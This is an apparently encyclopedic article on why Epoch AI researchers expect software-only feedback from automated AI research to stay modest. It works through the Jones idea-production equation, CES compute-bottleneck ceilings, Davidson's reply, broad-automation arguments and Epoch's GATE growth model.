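# Epoch AI researchers' forecasts that software-only feedback in AI progress stays modest

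## The software feedback loop and how it is modelled

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating AI progress in which AI systems improve their own software while the stock of computer chips stays the same. AI companies employ researchers to look for better algorithms, training data and training methods. Forecasters call the point at which AI systems could do all of this work full automation of AI research. After that point, each improvement in software would let the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, which would find the next improvement. Some forecasters expect this loop to produce many years' worth of progress in one year, while others expect progress to speed up only briefly.

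Much of the argument for a short burst comes from current and former staff of Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that measures and forecasts AI progress. For example, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett describe the loop in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* and argue that it would probably stall for lack of chips to run experiments on. Forecasters who expect an explosion mostly start from the same equation, which an economist devised in the 1990s for another purpose, so much of the dispute is about which numbers belong in the equation and what it leaves out.

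### Software, chips and experiments

Compute is the amount of computation available, which depends on the number and speed of chips. Software progress gets more AI capability out of the same chips. Epoch researcher Anson Ho explains the difference in Epoch AI's newsletter using a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. The line for one kind of model rises as training compute increases. A new technique, such as a better way of filtering the training data, shifts the line to the left, so the same capability takes less compute. If the technique cuts the compute needed to a third, a lab can either train an equally good model with that smaller amount or use all its compute to train a model that would otherwise have needed three times as much. Researchers call training compute multiplied by this gain "effective compute".

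Ho's best guess is that software now improves about tenfold a year on this measure, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He also points out a weakness in the measure. In distillation, a lab trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gets similar ability for much less compute. That shifts the line to the left, but it does not let the lab build anything more capable than the large model.

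Effective compute has grown because companies bought more and better chips and because software improved. The software feedback loop includes only the software improvements. If AI also sped up chip production, the number of automated researchers could grow faster, and the conditions for runaway growth would be easier to meet.

A company uses its chips to serve users of its existing models, to carry out the final training run, and to test research ideas. Epoch AI defines the final training run as the one that produced the version a company released. Compute used to test research ideas is called experiment compute. To find out whether a new method works on large models, a lab usually has to try it on fairly large models.

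AI companies spend most of their research and development compute budgets on work other than final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they went public, and final runs accounted for 22.6% and 12.3% of it, respectively. The rest went mostly to experiments, but also to synthetic data and unreleased models. Because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. The sample is only three companies, but they differ greatly in size and country, and final runs were a minority of spending at each.

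After full automation, the same chips would also have to run the automated researchers, which would leave fewer chips for experiments.

### The Jones equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a simple law for how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Others have since applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted it to several kinds of software. For AI research it takes this form:

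dA/dt = A^(1−β) · F^λ

- A is the level of software efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
- F is research input, meaning the effective amount of research under way at a given moment.
- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.
- λ (lambda) measures how much is gained by putting more research to work at the same time.

Dividing both sides by A leaves the percentage growth rate of software on the left and A^(−β) · F^λ on the right, which makes the exponents easier to interpret. If β = 1, doubling software efficiency halves the percentage growth that a fixed research staff achieves, because the easy ideas have been used up. If λ = 0.5, a lab needs four times the research input to double its pace, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and wait for one another's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes". An older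 growth model by Paul Romer amounts to β = 0 and λ = 1, so a constant number of researchers produces constant growth forever. Later work on whole economies found that ideas get harder to find, which means β is above zero. The form above omits a constant multiplier that Erdil and colleagues include on the right-hand side. It sets the pace of growth but does not affect whether growth speeds up or slows down.

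The ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research, does bear on that. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. When λ = 1, collecting the A terms on one side of the equation shows that A^β is proportional to all the research done so far, ignoring the starting level. Doubling that total therefore multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is 2^r. For other values of λ, the result still holds as long as research input has grown exponentially. If r is 1, doubling cumulative research doubles efficiency, and if r is 2, it quadruples efficiency.

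Researchers can estimate r from historical growth rates. If software and research input have both grown at steady percentage rates, the growth in F^λ must have just offset the drag from A^(−β). The growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input then equals r = λ/β. For example, if software efficiency doubled every year and research input doubled every eighteen months, r would be 1.5. In his July 2026 report for Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell describes this as the conventional way to judge whether the loop explodes, and argues that the model needs a further parameter. Published estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1, with wide error bars.

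### Closing the loop

So far F has come from outside, from companies hiring people and buying chips. Full automation makes F depend on A. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the simplest version, in which A is the hours of human-equivalent research per unit of computation. With a fixed stock of compute c, research input is c times A, so doubling A doubles the research staff. Whether the extra staff outpaces the growing difficulty of the work depends only on r. Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Ajeya Cotra, known for her forecasts of AI timelines, called these outcomes "foom" and "fizzle".

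For example, if β = 1, so that λ = r, and F is proportional to A, then the percentage growth rate of software is proportional to A^(r−1). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

At r = 1.2 that factor is about 0.87. The doubling times form a geometric series with a finite sum, so infinitely many doublings fit into 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times the length of the first. If the first doubling took three months, software efficiency would go to infinity in a little under two years. At r = 0.7 the factor is about 1.23, and every doubling takes longer than the last. Growth never stops, but it keeps slowing. The table gives the total time in units of the first doubling.

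| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 30 | 273 |

If the first doubling takes three months, a million-fold gain takes less than two years at r = 1.2 and 68 years at r = 0.7. But the first few doublings look much alike in both cases, so it would be hard to tell early on which path the loop was following.

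The equation must break down before software efficiency becomes infinite, and the useful question is how far software improves before then. The breakdown could come from headroom, the distance between today's software and the best that could exist, or from F. The example counts only researchers in F, but research also needs experiments, and Epoch AI warned that better software may not much reduce the compute these take. If so, the simple model overstates the case for an explosion. Economists address this by making F a function of both researchers and compute, usually a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. When neither can easily replace the other, F stops rising with A however many researchers the chips can run.

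In the loop above, A must measure how many AI researchers a chip can run, which depends on how much compute a finished model uses to operate. But most data on software progress measure how much compute a lab needs to train a model of a given ability. More efficient training can give a lab smarter researchers instead of more of them, and converting that added ability into an equivalent number of researchers requires an assumption that is not in the equation.

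### What "modest" means here

In this debate, feedback is modest if automating AI research speeds up software progress only a few-fold, or if the speed-up ends after a small total gain.

Whether software feedback stays modest depends on more than whether r is below 1. Suppose λ = 0.7 and β = 1, and software efficiency tripled every year before automation. If full automation then immediately multiplies research input tenfold, the growth rate jumps by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five, and starts to decay because r is below 1. It returns to its old value a little under two and a half years later, when software has improved about 215-fold. On the old trend, the gain over the same period would have been 14-fold. So even a temporary speed-up of a few-fold can produce a good deal of extra progress in a short time. Conversely, the total gain can be modest when r is above 1. With r = 1.2 and room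 for only three more doublings, progress would accelerate until it reached the ceiling, for a total gain of eightfold.

Erdil and Barnett forecast a small total gain. They argue that if researchers and compute are about as hard to substitute for each other as labour and capital are in American manufacturing, a software-only singularity would "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency". Ho is less certain. He thinks AI progress "would definitely speed up" and leans towards strong compute bottlenecks, but he still gives something like a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

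Although Erdil and Barnett expect software feedback to stay modest, they expect AI to eventually outperform people at nearly all economically valuable work, and they think economic growth could reach ten times today's rate or more. Unlike those who predict an intelligence explosion, they expect this to come from more chips and wide use of AI across the economy. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, which he said most people in the world would find quite aggressive.

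### Epoch AI and its authors

Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho were among the seven founding members named in Epoch AI's 2022 launch announcement. They wrote the 2024 paper on idea production with Erdil, who also wrote many of the newsletter essays arguing for modest feedback, some with Barnett. Ho is still at Epoch as a senior researcher. Trammell is a research scholar at Stanford, according to his university staff profile, *Philip Anthony Webb Trammell*. Parker Whitfill has written with Ho on how one might test for a software intelligence explosion. He and Cheryl Wu also wrote *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which estimates how well AI companies can substitute researchers for compute.

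Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu have left Epoch AI for Mechanize, a start-up that Besiroglu launched in April 2025 with the aim of automating all human work. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online...*, reported on 23 April that Barnett had already gone and that Besiroglu and Erdil would stay "for another month or so". None of the three appears on the staff list in Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*. Mechanize's business is the broad automation of ordinary jobs, where their forecasts also place most of the value of AI.

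Much of this writing appeared in Epoch AI's weekly newsletter, *Gradient Updates*. Its posts give their authors' views, which Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse, and the essays do not rest on a single Epoch forecast. When Epoch presented the 2024 estimates, it wrote that they are not strong evidence for a software singularity but do not rule one out. Erdil and Barnett judged that a singularity would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. Epoch's staff page also lists as a research advisor Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research sets off a software singularity.

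## The argument that fixed compute limits the speed-up

In March 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in an essay for Epoch AI that automating AI research would probably not speed up AI progress dramatically. They granted that the odds of a software explosion would be even if progress depended only on researchers' effort. But an explosion requires software to improve by many factors of ten, and they thought effort alone most likely could not deliver that much.

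The Epoch AI researchers preferred a model with two inputs, data and researchers' thinking. Labs get much of this data from experiments, which take compute. Automation would multiply the researchers, but with a fixed stock of chips it would not multiply the compute available to test their ideas. If thinking and data are complements, so that more of one soon stops helping without more of the other, software progress speeds up only until experiments run short. Speeding it up further would require making and installing more chips. AI could speed up that work too, but only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably in the industries that supply it. The feedback would then no longer run through software alone.

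Software efficiency and experiment compute have each grown about three- to fourfold a year, which Erdil and Barnett took as a sign that experiments matter. They added that one cannot tell from the similar growth rates how strongly research labor and compute complement each other, and the length of any software explosion depends on that.

### Why research input reaches a ceiling

Erdil and Barnett did not write out a CES function for these two inputs, but Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the non-profit Forethought, did so when he answered them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). For AI research the function is:

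F = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

- F is research input, the same F as in the Jones equation.
- K is experiment compute, and L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ (rho) expresses the same information in the form the formula needs.

If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, firms with an elasticity (σ) of 0.7 use about 7% more equipment per worker, and firms with an elasticity of 1 use about 10% more.

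If K and L are measured in units of today's amounts, K, L and F all start at 1. Suppose automation then makes L grow while K stays at 1. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. Only αK^ρ remains in the sum, so F approaches α^(1/ρ) times K and cannot exceed it, however many researchers are added. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so the labour term and F both grow without limit. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, F = K^α · L^(1−α), in which F also grows without limit, though more slowly than L.

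The table gives research input as a multiple of today's, with equal weights on labour and compute (α = 0.5).

| σ | 10 times today's research labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |

At σ = 0.7, a hundredfold increase in research labour brings F most of the way to its ceiling. The first column is nearly the same for σ = 0.7 and σ = 0.83, although the ceiling for σ = 0.83 is six times as high. A lab that increased its research staff tenfold on the same chips would therefore have trouble telling from the results which ceiling applied.

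The ceiling is proportional to experiment compute, K. If a lab moved half of its experiment chips to running automated researchers, the ceiling would fall by half. If better software let the lab run more experiments on the same chips, the ceiling would rise, which is one of Davidson's main objections to the argument.

### The comparison with American factories

Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they looked at other parts of the economy. Their example was *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, in which the economists Oberfield and Raval (2014) used data on individual plants to estimate how easily US manufacturing replaces labour with capital. Oberfield and Raval counted both substitution within plants and shifts of production between plants. They estimated σ at about 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole and found that it had been stable since 1970.

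With σ = 0.7, ρ is about −0.43. If the weights are equal, the ceiling is 0.5^(1/ρ) = 2^2.33, or about 5, so unlimited researchers on today's chips would supply about five times today's research input. Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets a ceiling of 6.

Erdil and Barnett did not show how they reached their forecast that the loop would fizzle out within an order of magnitude, and Davidson wrote that he was not sure where the figure came from. The Jones equation is one way to derive it.

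If the growth rate of software, A^(−β) · F^λ, and A itself are measured in units of their values just before automation, both start at 1. After automation F is at most 5, so the growth rate is at most 5^λ · A^(−β). This upper bound falls back to 1 when A = 5^(λ/β) = 5^r. If r = 1, software can improve at most fivefold before growth returns to its old pace. The limit is about threefold if r = 0.7 and about sevenfold if r = 1.2. It stays below tenfold as long as r is below about 1.4, so Erdil and Barnett's claim holds on these assumptions.

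For example, suppose that λ = β = 1, that software efficiency tripled every year before automation, and that F jumps to its ceiling of 5 on the first day, the most favourable case. Software at first improves five times as fast as before, but each gain makes the next one harder to find. After about nine months, efficiency has risen fivefold and the growth rate has returned to its old value. On the old trend, efficiency would have risen a little more than twofold in those nine months and taken about a year and a half to rise fivefold, so automation has saved the lab about nine months.

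From then on, efficiency rises by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth keeps falling, and a little under two and a half years after automation it drops below the old trend. The drop below the old trend assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed. The old trend relied on companies buying more chips every year, which they would probably continue to do.

In this calculation the feedback loop contributes very little, so automation gives the lab a one-time speed-up that then fades. When researchers were the only input and r was 1.2, with β = 1, every doubling of software efficiency raised the growth rate by about 15%. With the same returns but σ = 0.7, once a lab has ten times today's research labour, doubling that labour raises F by only about 18%, while the added difficulty of the work halves the growth rate. As a result, the growth rate falls by almost 40%. Even the first doubling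 of labour, which raises F by 38%, does not make up for the added difficulty. With equal weights, r would have to be above 2 for growth to accelerate by itself even at the start, and this is also true at σ = 1.

The result depends on three numbers, including r. If r is above 1.4, software can improve more than tenfold before growth returns to its old rate, even with a ceiling of 5.

The ceiling is also sensitive to the weight α, which is the share of the research budget that goes to compute if a lab divides its budget efficiently. With σ still at 0.7, the ceiling is 2.3 for a lab that spends 70% of its research budget on compute and about 17 for one that spends 30%. A compute-heavy lab gains less from free researchers because researchers were a smaller part of its costs.

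The third is σ itself. In a later version of the manufacturing study, published in *Econometrica*, Oberfield and Raval (2021) gave a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and found a slight decline since 1970. At the bottom of that range the ceiling is only 2, which supports Erdil and Barnett's argument. Estimates from other fields vary more widely. Davidson reports that economists' figures for ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to σ between about 0.45 and 0.87 and to ceilings between about 2 and 100. The 2014 version also found that σ varies even within manufacturing and is substantially higher in less-developed countries. A figure for American factories is a reasonable starting point when nothing better exists, but it can't establish whether the ceiling for an AI lab is 5 or 50.

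Those two ceilings also correspond to similar values of σ, about 0.77 for a ceiling of 10 and about 0.85 for a ceiling of 50. Estimates made inside AI companies would have to be very precise to tell these apart. The first attempt, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used two specifications that gave opposite answers on whether researchers and compute are complements at all.

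### Earlier automation of research

Erdil and Barnett's second piece of evidence is that people have automated parts of research for decades without causing explosive progress. Specialised software libraries saved researchers from coding common operations themselves, laboratory equipment reduced physical labour, and tools built on large language models have recently sped up coding. Erdil and Barnett judge that the benefits were "rather marginal", and they infer that research tasks are fairly strong complements, meaning that when one task is sped up, the others still limit overall progress.

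In a podcast about their differing timelines, Erdil and Barnett discussed the similar case of mathematics. Erdil granted that scientific progress may need mathematics, but said that mathematics is one input to a process with probably hundreds of bottlenecks. He thought AI systems that only automated mathematics would not suddenly bring a wave of exotic new technologies.

The argument supports the claim that partial automation has modest effects, but it is much weaker evidence about full automation. Suppose a research project consists of ten required tasks that take equal time. If AI does five of them instantly and at no cost, researchers finish projects twice as fast. If it does nine, they finish ten times as fast. If it does all ten, the researchers' time no longer limits the work, and the pace depends on whatever else is scarce.

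If tasks are strongly complementary, automation should therefore bring small gains for a long time and then a large jump when the last tasks are automated. The history of libraries and laboratory equipment that Erdil and Barnett describe is consistent with both their own forecast and an explosion after full automation. It is stronger evidence against forecasts in which research speeds up enormously while people still do a fair share of the tasks.

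Libraries and equipment could have raised researchers' output several-fold over the decades without accelerating progress, if the gain only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Erdil and Barnett do not estimate what progress would have been without the tools, so how much the tools helped remains a matter of judgement.

Lastly, the history concerns complementarity between one research task and another, whereas the ceiling in the CES function comes from complementarity between research labour as a whole and compute. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that past automation does not directly inform the second kind, and offer it only as something to include in one's prior, the starting estimate before direct evidence. Researchers also gained access to far more compute over the same decades, so the period does not show what happens when labour grows and compute does not.

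### How confident the authors are

Erdil and Barnett say a software-only singularity should by default be treated as unlikely. They write that because the evidence is of low quality, they cannot rule out that AI research is an unusual part of the economy where σ is 1 or more, which would make a singularity possible in principle. Davidson's view is closer to theirs than the title of his reply might suggest. He thinks a ceiling below ten times today's speed is implausible for AI research, but he puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at only 10–40%. He defines an explosion as a gain in effective compute of at least five orders of magnitude within a year.

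A month later, in his essay on multi-decade timelines, Erdil assigned about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few consecutive months while the world's stock of compute no more than doubled. He called his arguments against such a singularity "not very strong" and said that it would be about as likely as not if they failed. Assuming that a singularity is ruled out if the arguments hold, these figures imply that he gave them roughly a one-in-five chance of failing.

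The 10% figure fits the CES model fairly well. A tenfold speed-up is impossible if the ceiling is 5. With equal weights and λ = 1, it would require σ above about 0.77, and higher still if λ is below 1. Most of Erdil's 90% then reflects a view that σ for AI research is closer to the estimate for manufacturing than to 1, or that some other obstacle prevents the speed-up first. His essay lists two such obstacles. He thinks a researcher's job is harder to automate than people assume when they focus on coding and reasoning, and that many important software innovations work only at large compute scales.

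Besiroglu and Erdil discussed the same point on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025, in the episode *AGI is still 30 years away*. Patel objected that OpenAI had beaten Google DeepMind with far less compute, so compute could hardly be what holds research back. Erdil answered that complementarity works in both directions. He said a lab with many chips but a dysfunctional culture is short of good research effort and will lose to a lab with a better team. In the CES function too, F stays low if either input is scarce. Erdil thought the open question was how many orders of magnitude software could improve on a roughly fixed stock of chips before compute became the scarce input. He compared the two inputs to an army's leadership and its number of soldiers, and said an excellent general with 100 men will not get very far.

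Patel also cited a survey by Daniel Kokotajlo, in which AI researchers said that with one-thirtieth of their compute they would still make about a third of their usual progress. The CES function can fit this answer with or without easy substitution between compute and researchers, depending on λ. With σ = 0.7 and equal weights, a thirtyfold cut in compute reduces F to about a tenth. If λ is 0.5, progress then falls to about a third, matching the survey. If λ is 1, the same answer requires σ of about 1.8, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes and remove the ceiling.

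Erdil's reservation was instead that a single researcher who loses compute still benefits from discoveries other people make with theirs, so the answers are weak evidence about what would happen if the whole industry had thirty times less. He said nobody has run that experiment, so direct evidence on the strength of complementarity is hard to get.

Besiroglu agreed that the data are poor and said they are likely to stay poor. To measure how well one input replaces another, economists need a company to increase one enormously while holding the other fixed, which companies rarely do because it wastes money. Some AI labs have several teams working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and give them different amounts of compute and staff. Besiroglu said he would like to see the results, which to his knowledge no lab has published, but he doubted they would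 change his view much because the imbalances are still small compared with what full automation would bring.

When Patel asked how likely a software-only singularity would be if artificial general intelligence arrived in 2027, Besiroglu conceded that the chance was "quite high". He reasoned that the systems would have arrived before compute had grown very much, so software must have been improving a great deal. His doubts about a singularity are therefore tied to his expectation that human-level AI will take far more compute and many more years. Barnett and Erdil signed the same argument about compute, although Barnett's timelines are shorter. In their own podcast, Barnett expected several consecutive years of economic growth above 5% to begin within about 10 to 15 years, and Erdil within about 35.

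Erdil repeated the argument in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, published soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. He said that automating research effort alone would be useful but would not "drive this enormous capabilities progress". In the same article, Davidson called limited compute the strongest objection to an explosion and said he hoped it might stop one fairly early.

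## The argument that broad automation matters more than automated research

Limited compute is only one of Erdil and Barnett's reasons for expecting modest software feedback. In the same essay for Epoch AI, they expect most of AI's value to come from ordinary work across the economy, even once AI can do research better than people. They also expect most of the feedback from AI to come through rising output and investment, with little added by the loop inside AI companies. They dispute the belief, common among the heads of those companies, that AI will change the world mainly by speeding up research. They find versions of it in essays by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and in an interview with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

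### How much research adds to growth

Erdil and Barnett accept that automating all research and development (R&D), and nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth. They claim, based on a breakdown of past growth in the United States, that automating other work would add more.

US labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of that came from capital deepening, meaning more equipment and buildings per worker. Total factor productivity (TFP), the growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain, rose by about 0.8% a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points of this to R&D paid for by private firms. The economists Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that publicly funded R&D, which is about a quarter of all R&D spending, accounts for about another quarter of TFP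 growth. Private and public R&D together therefore added about 0.4 points a year, or about a fifth of labour productivity growth. Erdil and Barnett credit much of the rest of TFP growth to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

They also compare how strongly output responds to labour and to R&D. A 1% increase in labour raises US output by about 0.6%, an elasticity of 0.6. They put the elasticity of R&D at about a fifth of that, or 0.12. If these elasticities stayed constant as the inputs grew, a hundred times more labour would multiply output by about 16, while a hundred times more R&D would less than double it. The US also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so there is far more work outside research for AI to take over.

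This accounting may miss some of the benefits of research, which often go to firms that did not pay for it. To address this objection, Erdil and Barnett tried the parameters of an influential 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who assume that R&D drives all TFP growth. The elasticity for R&D then rises to about 0.3, still half that for labour. Erdil and Barnett think the assumption is unsupported, because TFP differs between countries and periods for many reasons besides research.

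By the same figures, AI workers would raise output more in research than elsewhere while there are still few of them. Output responds five times as strongly to labour as to R&D, but the US employs about 20 times as much labour outside research. If all R&D spending went on researchers, adding AI workers to research would raise output about four times as much as adding the same number elsewhere, or ten times as much with the higher elasticity. A company renting out AI workers might still send them to ordinary jobs, since research takes years to pay off and, as Erdil and Barnett point out, the firm that does it captures only part of the benefit. An AI company that uses them to improve its own models is better placed to keep the gain.

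### Which jobs AI could take over first

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to automate other work before science, because a research job takes much more than abstract reasoning. Many forecasters expect the reverse, because AI models are already good at mathematics and coding. O*NET, a survey of American occupations, lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. Erdil and Barnett judged that a system could do 6 of them with linguistic, logical and mathematical ability alone, including writing journal articles and applying for grants. Those 6 included only one of the five most important tasks, standardising drug doses and procedures. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations, and concluded that much of the work takes physical presence or complex use of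 a computer.

To do a whole research job, an AI system would have to operate software, coordinate with colleagues, complete long projects and often handle equipment. Erdil and Barnett argue that by the time such a system exists, AI will probably have taken over many jobs that are more routine. They expect several years or decades in which AI surpasses people at some tasks but remains worse at others that the economy needs. Workers would lose jobs in several waves before AI caused any explosion in technology, so public opinion about AI would probably have changed greatly by then. They call this scenario a "general automation explosion".

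The count of 6 out of 14 depends on the authors' own guesses, and medical science is a poor stand-in for AI research because people who improve AI software work at computers and need no laboratory skills. Erdil makes a narrower claim in his essay on timelines, which fits AI research better. He says AI research should not be much easier to automate than remote work in general.

AI companies also have reasons to automate their own research early. They pay their researchers very high salaries, and they have large records of code and experiments to train models on. A bad research idea usually wastes only some compute, whereas a surgeon's mistake can kill someone. Few laws require a person to do the research. AI could therefore take over AI research well before it takes over research in general.

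### Very fast growth without a software explosion

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, had already explained why an economy that invests the extra output from automation in chips and capital could grow as fast as Erdil and Barnett expect. Erdil and Besiroglu define growth as explosive if world output in a year is more than 30% above its previous peak. Measuring from the peak excludes years when the economy is only recovering from a disaster.

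Their first argument uses a simple production function:

Y = A · K^κ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, and K is capital, including AI systems that do the work of people. The exponent κ (kappa) measures how strongly output responds to capital, and A improves according to the Jones equation. Doubling cumulative research multiplies A by 2^r, and doubling capital multiplies output by 2^κ. Doing both multiplies output by 2^(r+κ), which is more than 2 whenever r + κ is above 1. The extra output then funds a still larger increase in both inputs, and growth accelerates. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimated r at about 0.32, so κ only has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. Economists often assume that κ is 1, because twice as many factories with twice as many AI workers should produce twice as much.

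A software explosion requires r to exceed 1 because the stock of chips is fixed. If the economy can also build chips, factories and power plants, a much lower r is enough. Someone can therefore doubt a software explosion and still expect an economic one.

The second argument doesn't depend on technological progress. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that chips matching the human brain's computing power would cost about $15,000. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, and one such system did the work of an average American worker, the economy could add workers very quickly by buying chips. They calculate that output would grow by more than 30% a year if the economy invested at least about a fifth of its output, as Western countries have done in the past. Their third argument is that automating most work within a few years could raise output enormously in a short time, even if growth slowed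 afterwards.

Erdil and Besiroglu also examined nine counterarguments, including regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, and a preference for goods made by people. They thought regulation could prevent explosive growth, but generally only with lasting global coordination. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warned against confidence in that figure because they were applying the models far outside the range of data economists have tested them on.

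### How GATE models automation

In March 2025 Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, which simulates how AI automation could affect the world economy. Erdil started the project, and Besiroglu, Barnett, Ho, Jaime Sevilla and the economist Andrei Potlogea worked on it with him. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a world in which a single planner decides how to use output so that people's consumption is worth as much as possible over the long run. The model works in a loop:

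1. The planner spends part of world output on chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. Buying chips very quickly is disproportionately expensive, and the chip stock loses about 30% of its value each year.
2. Hardware research gets more computation out of each dollar spent on new chips. Software research gets more out of every chip, old or new. The result is a stock of effective compute.
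3. The planner divides effective compute between training and running AI systems. The largest training run mostly determines the share of tasks that AI can do. This share starts at 10% and reaches 100% at about 10^36.5 operations, roughly 60 billion times the largest run at the start of 2025.
4. The compute left after training runs "digital workers" on the tasks AI can do, while people move to the other tasks.
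5. Digital workers, people and capital produce the next year's output, and the planner reinvests part of it.

GATE treats tasks as complements, so the tasks that AI cannot do limit the output of the whole economy, which economists call a Baumol effect. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, slightly below the 0.7 that Oberfield and Raval estimated between labour and capital in manufacturing. If AI supplied unlimited labour for 30% of tasks in an economy with no previous automation, and the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, total labour input would rise about 2.5-fold. It would rise about 1.7-fold if those workers stopped working.

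Even with these bottlenecks, growth in the model during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, according to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post announcing the model. Investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the post was published. Under conservative assumptions, the world still accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

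Some of this growth comes well before full automation. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that with default settings growth could pass 20% a year when AI could do 30% of tasks, while 30% growth required AI to do 50–70% of tasks. They then slowed growth by assuming that investors undervalue research, that investors see a 50% chance that automation will never go beyond 30% of tasks, and that displaced workers cannot change jobs. Growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and became explosive around full automation.

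GATE and the fixed-compute argument therefore reach very different results from similar elasticities. Progress stalls in the CES calculation for AI research because the number of chips is fixed, whereas in GATE the planner keeps buying chips and AI keeps taking over the tasks that were limiting economic growth.

Potlogea and Ho do not take the model's numbers literally. The default settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025 and that the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI warns users that the model's outputs depend on its assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts, and that the broad patterns are more reliable than the quantities. In its 2025 impact report, Epoch AI listed calibrating the model with real-world data as further work.

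### What GATE assumes about software

Software progress in *GATE* follows the Jones equation with a ceiling added:

growth rate of S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ · (log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S₀)

- S is software efficiency, and S₀ is its value at the start of 2025, which the model sets to 1.
- I is money spent on software research, $5 billion a year at the start.
- φ (phi) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as β does in the Jones equation, and λ measures the returns to spending more at once.
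- θ (theta) makes the growth rate match an estimated 70% a year at the start.
- S_max is the highest efficiency software can reach. The last factor is 1 at the start and falls to 0 as S approaches S_max.

The paper's table of parameters has a default S_max of 10,000, but the explanation beneath it has 100,000. Users can choose any value from 50 to 100 million. With an S_max of 10,000, the last factor has halved by the time software has improved 100-fold.

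Epoch's team calls this parameter highly speculative and offers three rough ways to estimate it. One compares the training compute of a leading image-recognition model with a theoretical minimum, and suggests that software could improve by about ten orders of magnitude. Another compares the computation a human brain does in 30 years with an estimate of the computation needed to train human-level AI, and suggests about twelve. The third starts from the roughly four orders of magnitude gained since 2014 and assumes that four more are more likely than not. The default is close to the third estimate, which is low for a ceiling because software will probably pass it. Other estimates of how much software can still improve also vary widely.

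With GATE's default settings, the ceiling matters less than the returns to spending. Epoch's team starts from λ = 0.4, an estimate for human work on the chess program Stockfish, and multiplies it by 0.35 because money buys research labour at diminishing returns, which gives 0.14. Raising spending a thousandfold therefore makes software improve only about 2.6 times as fast. To make it improve ten times as fast at the start, the planner would have to spend about 14 million times as much, more than 600 times world output. The default settings therefore allow at most about a few-fold speed-up, however capable AI becomes.

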